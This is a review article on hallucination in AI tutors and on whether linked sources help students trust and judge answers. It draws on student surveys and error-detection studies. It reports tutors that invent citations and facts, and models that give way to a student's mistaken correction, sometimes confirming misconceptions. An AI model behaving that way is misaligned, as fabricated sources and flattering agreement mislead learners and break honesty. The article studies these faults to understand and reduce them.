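# Hallucination in AI tutors and whether links to sources restore students' trust

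## AI tutors, invented answers, and what it means to trust well

An AI tutor answers students' questions or guides their work using a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and produces new text from them. Some AI tutors are general chatbots that students use for study, and others serve a single course. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom and found that 95% used AI in some way and 61% had asked it to explain concepts while they prepared assessed work. False results or hallucinations made 35% of them less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 51% a year earlier.

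OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known general system. Its study mode, released in July 2025, asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes instead of giving a finished answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company produced this behaviour by giving the model written instructions, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes" so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback. Study mode runs on the same models as the rest of ChatGPT, so the difference is in how it teaches. OpenAI's help page tells users to double-check important information, including homework and exams.

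Thomas Thesen, a professor at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, and Soo Hwan Park built NeuroBot TA for Thesen's course in neuroscience and neurology and followed 190 medical students who had access to it. According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025), the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which first finds passages in a chosen collection and then writes an answer from them. The collection consists of the course's textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines. NeuroBot TA answers only what these materials can support, and some students found that scope frustratingly narrow.

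A tutor of this kind can also show students where an answer came from. *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education* describes EduBot, an assistant for four university courses that displayed the passage it had drawn on from the slides, textbook chapter or problem set. Many designers now offer a linked source, a citation that the student can open to see course material or a web page, as the remedy for doubt about an answer.

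### Hallucination and its causes

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, invented or unsupported by the source it names. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, use the word similarly broadly, for a family of output faults regardless of mechanism, and include outdated content. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* adds faulty reasoning.

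Readers can detect these faults in different ways. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) collected examples from senior computer engineering students. One student asked a model for a scientist's biography and received dates, education and achievements, but an online check showed that some of these details were wrong or made up. A reader can catch invented facts by comparing them with another account of the same subject. Another student asked a model for the sources behind its suggestions and got references to works that do not exist, which a reader can discover just by searching for the titles.

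A student who checks only that a reference exists will miss a real one that does not support the claim. Suppose a tutor states that a certain drug halves the risk of stroke and links to a real lecture slide about the drug that does not mention stroke. Only a student who opens the slide and compares it with the tutor's statement will notice. The claim may still be true, as Colson and Ballard point out, since a correct statement can carry a citation to an article that never made it. A source can also support a claim but be wrong or out of date itself.

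In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but has no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid if used as a yes-or-no judge. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.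 The result holds even when the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and human raters, whose judgments steer the later training, tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A student can't detect any of this from the prose, since the three wrong birthdays had the same form as a right one.

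### Why learners have trouble judging the answers

Someone who knows a subject can catch many wrong answers just by reading them, but a student usually asks because they lack that knowledge. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) notes that fluent output can be most persuasive to the learners least able to challenge it.

Some errors in an AI tutor's feedback are easier for students to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) evaluated feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. One question was about owning dogs and cats, but the model's feedback mentioned birds and fishes, which any student who had read the question could recognize as a mistake. In six other pieces of feedback, the model treated the Spearman and Pearson correlation coefficients alike and left out that Spearman's is valid for ordinal data, which can only be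 ranked. A student who is just learning the difference would have no reason to suspect an error. The paper makes the plausible assumption that convincing errors like these do more lasting harm, since an error the student notices may even prompt useful extra work.

This difficulty also skews which errors students can report. Invented citations and facts dominated the examples that Shoufan and Esmaeil collected, and they suspect this is because such errors are easier to check, not because they are more common. Their engineering students mostly caught errors in programming and other technical subjects, where they had some knowledge and where code either runs or fails. Shoufan and Esmaeil also describe a "verification paradox" in which people accept AI suggestions more readily when a task is hard, which is also when students are least able to verify them.

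Students can still catch some of a tutor's errors. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that checking a claim requires prior knowledge that the claim must fit, but less knowledge than the claim would teach. A student who knows that no probability exceeds 1 can reject an answer of 1.3 without knowing how to find the right one. A source can help students check more claims, because many who could not have written a textbook paragraph can still see that it contradicts the tutor. The case for linked sources rests largely on this ability, and it assumes that students read the paragraph.

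### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much a person says they believe an answer or a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is acting on an answer, for example by adopting it as one's own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, and treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour.

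Students can rely on AI even when they don't trust it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students expressed little trust in AI and mentioned its hallucinations and weak mathematics. They still used it heavily, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a student's trust rating can be a poor guide to how much they use AI.

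Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis hold that agreement rates cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because they mix good and bad acceptances. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. This procedure lets researchers distinguish a person who adopted a right answer from one who already held it. It suits tutoring less well, since a student with a genuine question may have no first answer to record.

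Trust is calibrated when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and its overall level matches how often the system is right. Several definitions in the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) mention only the match between a user's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness or performance. A match in the overall level is not enough, because someone who accepts 80% of the answers from a tutor that is right 80% of the time could be picking those answers at random.

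Kubsch separates these matters with two terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how readily the person trusts in general. Kubsch also judges calibration by the evidence available to the reader, so someone who believes a false claim that nothing they know contradicts still counts as calibrated. That seems a fair way to judge a student, but judging a tutor's design requires counting how many right and wrong answers its students accept.

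### A tutor that gives 100 answers

An invented example shows how these quantities can move in opposite directions. A tutor gives a student 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A sound decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The table compares the student's decisions without links, with links the student never opens, and with links the student opens and reads.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Gap between the two rates | Sound decisions (of 100) |
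|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 20 points | 72 |
| Links, never opened | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 5 points | 78 |
| Links, opened and read | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 65 points | 90 |

Unopened links reassure the student, who accepts 94 answers instead of 76 and makes 78 sound decisions instead of 72. But the student becomes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrinks from 20 points to 5. Underreliance falls from 16 answers to 4, while overreliance rises from 12 to 18. A designer who looked only at total acceptances or sound decisions would call the links a success.

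The number of sound decisions rises only because the tutor is usually right. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a student who becomes more willing to accept answers in general accepts 12 more right ones and 6 more wrong ones. A student who accepted everything without reading it would make 80 sound decisions, more than the student who left the links unopened. If the tutor were right less than two-thirds of the time, the same change in acceptance rates would lower the number of sound decisions.

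Signal detection theory quantifies the difference using sensitivity and a criterion. Sensitivity is z(acceptance rate for right answers) minus z(acceptance rate for wrong answers), where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of the area lies. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it is lower for a person who accepts answers more readily. Without links, the student's sensitivity is 0.59 and the criterion is −0.55. Unopened links lower sensitivity to 0.36 and the criterion to −1.46. Reading the sources raises sensitivity to 2.17 and leaves the criterion at −0.56, so the student becomes far better at choosing which answers to trust but hardly more trusting in general.

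If every answer has a link, an unopened link cannot help a student tell right answers from wrong ones. It could help somewhat if the tutor linked only answers that its sources supported. Colson and Ballard warn that citations and hyperlinks may raise a reader's confidence even though neither is evidence that a claim is valid. Reading the sources also takes time, which the table leaves out. A student who opens 100 passages has spent much of the time the tutor was meant to save, and Kubsch counts both checking everything and checking nothing as failures of calibration.

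Whether links to sources restore students' trust is two questions. The first is whether students believe and accept answers more when they carry links, which researchers can settle with ratings or acceptance counts. The second is whether links widen the gap between how often students accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Settling that requires a study that includes wrong answers and records what students do with them. The result depends largely on how often students open the links and on citation support, meaning whether the cited passage states or implies the claim the tutor attached it to.

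## What students say about why they distrust the answers

Students doubt AI tutors for different reasons, and a linked source can address only some of them. A student may have caught a tutor inventing a reference, may only have heard that chatbots make things up, or may have received a correct explanation that used a method the course does not teach. Most of the evidence on these reasons comes from surveys and interviews in which students describe their own beliefs and habits.

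### How widespread the doubt is

In April 2025, researchers at Duke University surveyed 136 students about AI. Duke's *Gauging Duke Students' Perspectives on Generative AI* reports that they analysed the responses of 104 students, from more than 40 fields, after removing incomplete and duplicate entries and anyone who wrongly answered a question about whether unicorns exist. Duke's *AI Accuracy and Limitations* reports that 75% agreed that AI provides inaccurate answers, 62% that its answers are overly simplified, and 94% that it is not equally accurate in all areas of study.

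The 75% of students who agreed that AI provides inaccurate answers may have meant only that it sometimes does, which is true of every language model. Kalir and Chernik (2025), who help to direct the centre behind the survey, describe the same result as students saying that AI "often" provides inaccurate answers, which would be a stronger opinion. They also report that 73% of the same students trusted AI to paraphrase or summarize, 61% to help with coding and 61% to explain complex topics. If all 104 students responded to both statements, at least 36% of them agreed both that AI gives inaccurate answers and that they can trust it to explain things. These views are compatible, as with one respondent who used AI as a guide in maths and physics problems but had to double-check and correct its work.

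Students in interviews also trusted AI more on some topics than on others. For *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) chose 20 students at a US university, partly because they rated their own AI skills highly. Each student had up to ten minutes to learn about either the internet or the power grid with ChatGPT, and up to ten minutes to learn about the other with Google. The researchers then asked how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the students found each tool. One participant trusted ChatGPT on both topics because they were so well known that false information seemed impossible. This reasoning has some merit, since Kalai and colleagues expect many errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. But students need to know how well established a topic is to reason this way, and a beginner may not realize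 that a familiar subject contains obscure details.

Students also doubt other digital materials. *Digital learning resource use among Swedish medical students* (Bjurström, Lundkvist and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of students at all seven Swedish medical schools, conducted between October and December 2024, with 1,766 responses (a 20.2% response rate). Asked about the disadvantages of digital resources, 45.4% chose unreliable content. The question covered videos, flashcards and study websites as well as AI, so the figure does not measure distrust of AI. In written comments about AI, students praised its usefulness but differed in how much they trusted it, and they acknowledged that they needed to check it against authoritative sources.

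### Whether concern is falling as models improve

The two polls that Stephenson and Armstrong compare give the best view of change over time. Both asked undergraduates to pick the reasons that made them less likely to use AI for their studies. The share who picked false results or hallucinations fell from 51% to 35%, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points. Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments* (2025) gives the earlier sample as 1,041, and the later one, from December 2025, was about the same size.

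Better models may explain part of that fall, but students also became less worried about things unrelated to accuracy. The share put off by the risk of a cheating accusation fell from 53% to 42%, and the share put off by their institution's bans or discouragement fell from 31% to 21%. Students may have grown used to AI. Concern about the environment rose from 15% to 23%, however, so the decline did not extend to every concern. The question was also about what deters students from using AI, so a student who expects errors and uses it anyway had no reason to pick hallucinations.

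Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain between 16 and 29 April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) reports that 85% of the students who used AI had found problems in its output. The most common were factual errors (37%) and hallucinations such as made-up sources or statistics (31%). King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* puts the figure at 89% for students who use AI for their studies, and adds that the problems were serious or moderate for 45%.

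Together, the surveys suggest that errors put fewer students off than before, although most students still run into them. But the King's survey cannot show a trend, because it is the first of its kind and its questions differ from Stephenson and Armstrong's. All the samples come from universities, so they are a poor guide to what school pupils think.

### The faults students describe

In the autumn of 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil put three open questions about hallucination to 63 senior computer engineering students through the course website Moodle. Open questions let students describe the errors in their own words, whereas polls with fixed options mainly show how many students worry about them. The students' degree includes courses in which they use large language models (LLMs) to write and debug code, explain concepts and help with research. The first question was "Describe one or more relevant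 examples where you observed LLM hallucination!" The second asked how they identify hallucinations, and the third whether they knew why hallucinations happen.

One researcher sorted the answers into themes and the other reviewed the sorting, agreeing with 87% of it for the first question and 93% for the other two. They resolved disagreements by discussion. Fifty-eight students gave meaningful answers to the first question, making 152 comments, 87 of which described problems with the output. Because one student could make several comments, the percentages of comments do not show how many students had a given complaint. The question was also worded as if every student had seen a hallucination, so the answers cannot show how common that experience is.

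Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other problem. One student asked for a journal paper and got a PDF that students had shared on a university's site. Invented information was the second most common problem. In one case, a student asked a model to summarize a scientific paper, and the summary included fake statistics and references that were not in the original. This is relevant to tutors that work from course material, because the model invented details even though it had been given the paper.

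Several students complained that the model gave wrong answers in a confident tone. One student received code that looked correct but failed when run on an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. Another 14% of the comments described answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Some students said that the model ignored files they had attached or filled gaps in their questions with its own assumptions.

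Students also said that when they tried to correct a mistake, the model sometimes persisted in it and sometimes gave way too easily. One student tried a suggested fix that did not work, and the model's further suggestions led back to the first one. A student who supplied worked steps found that the model followed them even when they were wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that this makes arguing with a model a poor way to find the truth, since an apology and a new answer do not show that the new answer is right. Giving way too easily is especially serious in a tutor because it may confirm a student's misconception.

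Links to sources would help with only some of these reasons for distrust. A student could use a link to look up a suspicious reference or compare a claimed fact with a textbook. But a link would do little for an answer that doesn't address the question, and a model that changes its answer to agree with a mistaken student could still link to a relevant slide.

### Experience, warnings and fit with the course

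The complaints that Shoufan and Esmaeil collected and the problems in the King's survey both come from students' first-hand experience. The Duke figures are harder to interpret because a student who agrees that AI provides inaccurate answers may have noticed one or may only have heard about them.

Most of the students Divekar and colleagues interviewed had learned about AI from friends, classmates, coworkers or social media, and few mentioned teachers. Universities give mixed messages. According to Times Higher Education, a third of students in the King's survey said their university encouraged AI use, a third said it discouraged it, and the rest had received no clear guidance.

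How useful a student's distrust is probably depends on where it came from. A student who has seen a model invent references has learned to be careful with references. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may make students trust every answer less without helping them identify the wrong ones. None of these surveys tested this idea.

Some reluctance to use AI has little to do with whether its answers are true. The risk of being accused of cheating was the most common deterrent in both polls that Stephenson and Armstrong compare. Dan (2026), in *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, surveyed students on Georgia Tech's online master's course in computer science and analysed the responses of 44 who used AI at least occasionally for coursework. Asked for their main concern about using AI for each of 12 academic tasks, they named inaccurate information for debugging and quantitative problems. For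 brainstorming essay ideas, their main concern by far was that AI would weaken their critical thinking, which even good sources cannot resolve.

There is less evidence that students distrust an AI tutor because its answers do not fit the course. A correct answer can still use different notation, a different method or more advanced material than the lecturer expects. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students complained of generic answers, and one checked answers against the professor's slides, the book and class notes. But their comments do not make clear whether the answers were wrong or just did not fit the course. The Swedish survey provides closer evidence, although its question was about educational videos. In that survey, 43.4% of the medical students had difficulty judging whether the content applied in Sweden. If students had a similar doubt about an AI tutor's answer, a link to a lecture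 slide could settle it well because the slide shows what the course teaches, whereas a web page might show only that the claim is true somewhere.

Students can also distrust answers that don't fit what they know of their own community. In *LLM-Powered AI Tutors with Personas for d/Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Online Learners* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing learners watched a 15-minute video about augmented reality and questioned four AI tutors about it. One tutor was presented as a teaching assistant from Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf students. One participant grew suspicious of this tutor because its answers were long and included an augmented-reality tool that the participant had never heard anyone from Gallaudet mention. The participant also knew that "AI makes a lot of mistakes", which added to the suspicion.

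### How students explain hallucination

The third question in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey was "Do you know why LLMs hallucinate? Discuss!" Fifty-two students answered, nine of them with some uncertainty, and five others wrote that they did not know. Most gave the broadly correct explanation that hallucination comes from the way the models generate text. More than 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned prediction from statistical patterns, and others noted that a model produces an answer whether or not it has a basis for one.

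Other students thought the model searches a database for the closest match and makes something up if it finds nothing. Twenty comments blamed the training data, and half of those mentioned gaps in it. Gaps do contribute to errors, but a student who imagines a database may conclude that a model with complete and correct data would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues proved this false for pretrained models. A few students had other misconceptions, for instance that hallucination is a bug in the code.

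Students who think of the tutor as a database are partly right if it uses RAG, which does search a collection. But the language model that writes the answer can add claims that are not in the retrieved passages, as happened with the summarized paper. A student who thinks of the tutor as a search engine may therefore take a link as proof that the tutor copied the answer from the source.

Many of these students held the mistaken view even though they were about to finish a computing degree, so students of other subjects may well have a weaker grasp. However, the questionnaire was online and unsupervised, and one student mentioned having done some research first, so some of the better explanations may not have come from memory.

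### How students say they check answers

When asked how they identify hallucinations, 54 of the 63 students answered, and two said they could not. Shoufan and Esmaeil found 96 useful comments, of which 46% described verification. In 70% of those, or about a third of all the comments, the student used something outside the conversation, such as a textbook, a web search or a test run of the code. In the other 30%, the student went back to the same model.

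The rest described signs that made an answer feel wrong. Just under half of these comments mentioned answers that were illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off the point. Shoufan and Esmaeil find it contradictory that students who know a model can be convincingly wrong still rely on whether its answer convinces them. Relying on these signs can also lead students to reject correct answers, which often surprise learners. One student was suspicious of answers far from what they expected, even when they did not know how to solve the problem.

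Checking an answer by asking the model also has weaknesses. Some students repeat the question and take a different answer as a sign that the model is guessing. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3 when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but it would miss an error that the model repeats. Other students ask the model how confident it is or where its information comes from. Asking for sources can produce more invented references, as one of their classmates found.

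Times Higher Education reports that in the King's survey, 15% of students said they always verify AI's output, 28% said they usually do, and 19% said they rarely or never do. Some students have little to check against in their ordinary work, since 8% of those polled by Stephenson and Armstrong said they mostly use AI and rarely use traditional sources such as textbooks, lecture notes and web pages.

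Students probably check less often than these answers suggest, because most know they are supposed to check, and Shoufan and Esmaeil's students submitted their answers under their own names as part of their university work. "Usually" can also mean anything from glancing at the answer to carefully reading the cited page. Records of which links students open would be better evidence. Self-reports also leave out errors that students did not notice, which researchers can count only by using tests with known errors.

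### Invented citations, missing citations and the wish for sources

Wrong or invented sources were the leading complaint in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, and some respondents also treated a missing source as a warning sign. One student wrote that a hallucinated answer often sounds confident but lacks clear evidence, citations or logic. Divekar and colleagues also found that the lack of citations in ChatGPT's answers, together with the risk of false information, discouraged students from using it.

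Students reasonably distrust answers without sources and are reassured by answers that have them, but a source may be invented or irrelevant. If a tutor attaches a link to every answer, students no longer have a missing link to warn them, even when the answer is wrong.

Many students want links. In a follow-up survey, Dan asked which features would address concerns about inaccurate information and hallucinations. Sources that students could check were a dominant theme in the 53 usable answers. One student wanted the system to be "Always returning a clickable link to a source so it can be easily validated." Others asked for a percentage showing how reliable each answer was, a warning on content that might be invented, a view of the reasoning steps, or a plain statement when the system could not answer. The question itself named inaccuracy and hallucination, which invited suggestions like these.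 The respondents were computing students who earned participation credit, and their answers cannot establish whether they would use the features they requested.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants about tutors they had just tried. All four tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a transcript of the video. Three also passed on remarks from earlier students. Participants generally believed these remarks were real, but wanted the tutors to cite where they came from and give some background on the students who made them. Participants also liked answers that referred to particular moments in the video. One trusted a tutor more after it admitted that the video did not answer a question.

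The same participant liked how closely another answer followed the video, and felt able to use the tutor instead of rewatching the whole video. This helps a student who is short of time. But a visible connection to course material can also make students feel less need to return to that material, which is the opposite of what designers want when they add links for checking answers.

The participants' trust also depended on how a tutor was introduced. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in a tutor presented as experienced in supporting deaf students at 5.9 on average, and their trust in plain ChatGPT at 4.8. Both tutors used the same model, but they had different instructions and so gave different answers. The researchers did not measure whether one was more accurate. Students may therefore ask for sources and still base much of their trust on other things.

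Some students want citations to use in their own work rather than to check an answer. One person Divekar and colleagues interviewed preferred Google for writing a paper because its results could be cited, while using information from ChatGPT could get them into trouble. A link would meet that need even if the student never doubted the answer. It would also give the student a reason to open the source, though perhaps only long enough to copy its details.

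One of Dan's respondents objected that features meant to make AI seem trustworthy obscure how deceptive it can be, and argued that students need some scepticism to use it well. This objection applies most to features a student can take in at a glance, such as a confidence percentage or a row of links, and much less to a source the student opens and reads.

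## Tests of whether students notice wrong answers and act on their doubts

To count the errors that students miss, researchers need answers they know to be wrong and a record of how students respond to them. Some researchers give students an answer and ask whether it is right. Others plant errors in a tutor that people are using to learn, which is closer to ordinary study. Students who judged each answer in a short survey rejected more than nine in ten of the wrong ones, while learners using a tutor with planted errors reported only about one error in seven.

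### Answers that students know they must judge

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students at one university. Each student was given four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice physics questions, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. One solution in each subject was wrong. The students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence. They were told not to use AI.

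The students accepted only 6 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw (7.9%), but rejected 16 of the 76 right ones (21.1%). Twelve of those 16 mistaken rejections were on one electricity and magnetism question. Pooling the answers gives a sensitivity of about 2.2 and a criterion of about 0.3, which means the students distinguished right from wrong solutions well and leaned slightly towards rejection. The survey may have made them suspicious, since it included questions about AI errors and half of its solutions were wrong.

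Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.364 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.025). Students who felt more able to spot hallucinations also tended to do worse, but that correlation, −0.301, was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066). Deutsch and Oca interpret both results as poorer detection of hallucinations. However, the score counted all four judgments, and most of the mistakes were rejections of right answers, so the frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Four questions are also very few for ranking 38 people, and weaker students may use AI more.

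Students were highly confident in most of their judgments, whether right or wrong, including several of the six times they accepted a wrong solution.

Deutsch and Oca had first given GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 questions, 100 times each. It answered 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials correctly. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey check an answer by asking again to see if it changes, which would have wrongly reassured them on these two questions.

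Students can also miss errors that they know are there. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes a power engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find, explain and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. In autumn 2023, GPT-4's solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In spring 2025, the solution from OpenAI's o1 contained three errors. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and 7 found none.

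The main error in 2025 was in the strategy. The task was to choose circuit components that would minimize the reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) handled by the source as demand varied. The o1 model brought reactive power to zero at both ends of the demand range, which left 48 units in the middle. Moving the zero points a quarter of the way in from each end halves the worst case to 24 units. Most of o1's arithmetic was correct, so a student who checked only the calculations would have missed the mistake. One student first solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and was unsure how to proceed.

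The two classes had different students and somewhat different problems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the newer model. OpenAI's later o3 model got both circuit problems essentially right. The pattern is still plausible, because models make fewer errors as they improve, and the remaining errors may be closer to the mistakes students make themselves. When an error matches a misconception students already hold, they see no conflict between the tutor's answer and what they believe.

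The lowest detection rate in a graded task comes from King's Business School in London. In Dang and Nguyen's *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, 211 second-year economics and management students assessed a wrong ChatGPT answer, and only 20% identified the hallucination. The students had time, course materials and a strong reason to be careful. *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, the two researchers' article in Innovation News Network, adds that the question carried 15% of the assessment grade and that the answer came from ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. The instructions told students to judge the econometrics and ignore the style.

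Students with good academic results, strong writing and interpretive skills, and scepticism about AI were more likely to find the error. Skill at applying memorized knowledge helped less. The task was more demanding than Deutsch and Oca's. A student who guesses will get about half of yes-or-no judgments right but will rarely find a flaw in a page of econometrics. This probably explains much of the gap between 20% and 92%.

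Dang and Nguyen also tried to connect students' detection of errors with their attitudes. Two months after the coursework, they surveyed the class and told a random half of the students how few of their peers had found the error. Only 43 students responded. *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* reports that the informed students worried more about hallucinations and felt less confident of detecting them. But its printed averages show the opposite, with confidence at 3.35 on a four-point scale for the informed students and 1.69 for the others, probably because two columns were swapped. The survey did not ask how much students trusted AI's answers or test their detection again, so even if the text is right, it shows only that students worry more when they learn how few of their peers found the error.

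### Errors planted in a working tutor

Students have less attention for noticing a tutor's errors while they are trying to learn. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with a chatbot for introductory statistics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors on the topics that the 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, were studying. Participants could consult an online textbook and search engines at any time. They could also report problems with a button on every reply, and they earned a small bonus for correct reports.

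On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and the learners' belief in their own ability. This supports the assumption in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* that convincing errors do the most damage. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Participants also worked on the practice problems with the wrong explanation still in front of them, so lower scores may partly reflect copying rather than a lasting misconception.

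Dang and Nguyen looked later, at the final exam, and found no difference between students who had caught the error in the coursework and those who had missed it. By then, the lecturers had published solutions and feedback about the hallucination. The two results are consistent if a planted error does harm until somebody corrects it, but a student who learns something false from a chatbot at home may never be corrected. An exam on a whole course is also poorly suited to detecting one misunderstanding.

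Participants in the statistics study had access to good sources but mostly did not use them to catch errors. Some checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which fails when a learner knows little or has the wrong idea. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. A link to the right page would have saved them from searching for it, but would not by itself have given them a reason to check the reply.

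Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. A distrustful learner who reported every reply would also catch every error, so this result alone does not show that distrust improves judgment. People with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors, which seems to conflict with Deutsch and Oca's finding that frequent users judged less well. The studies measured different things, and people may learn from experience that chatbots fail without learning which answers are wrong. Non-native English speakers also reported fewer errors, and errors lowered the practice scores of women and of people with little prior knowledge more than those of others.

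The same team (Li, Song and colleagues) later changed the chatbot's style in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026). They found that shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to use other resources more. When the chatbot constantly expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, with mixed effects on learning.

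Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave students both correct and incorrect advice to distinguish overreliance from underreliance. Fifty undergraduates worked through 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Eight recommendations were correct, and six contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could ask the assistant follow-up questions before deciding whether to take its advice.

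Students who knew more programming tended to reject good advice less often (correlation −0.439). But programming knowledge had no significant correlation with following bad advice, and neither did anything else Pitts and colleagues measured beforehand, including general trust in AI and worry about incorrect advice. The study had 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation.

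Trust measured afterwards did correlate with overreliance (0.441), as did satisfaction (0.348). Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which accepting a suggestion without question strengthens a student's trust and makes them more likely to accept the next one. Since trust was measured after the task, a simpler explanation is that students may have trusted the assistant more because they missed its errors. A student who noticed none of the six faults had not seen the assistant make a mistake, whereas one who caught them all had seen it fail in nearly half the problems. Under either explanation, a tutor's satisfaction ratings will include high ratings from students it has misled.

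### Children who tested chatbots with hidden errors

Most error-detection research concerns university students, but Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, worked with 115 children aged 8 to 18, who built and tested their own chatbots. The children wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules and set its confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness on three-level scales. Older children could also have a second model check a reply, or compare two models themselves, side by side.

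The researchers deliberately made some of the chatbot's replies wrong. A separate model graded each child's set-up for clarity, specific rules and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially incorrect but still fluent and in the same style. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and the children could not turn it off. The wrong replies stopped once the set-up improved. Because children saw different numbers of errors, the study is better evidence of how they reason about faulty answers than of how many they catch.

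Some students clearly noticed wrong answers. One middle school pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information after it "started hallucinating a lot". The pupil thought the rule had worked because the chatbot's displayed reasoning mentioned double-checking. The workshop's hidden mechanism may have encouraged this belief, since it produced correct answers when the rules were clearer. Outside the workshop, a model's output can include a statement that a fact has been checked even when the fact is wrong.

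Children did not always expect a trustworthy chatbot to be right. Middle school pupils built 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment, deliberately making five give wrong answers and another five give nonsense. One pupil, who had built a science chatbot and one that gave false answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. If children judge trust this way, we can learn little from their trust ratings about whether they would believe a chatbot's answers.

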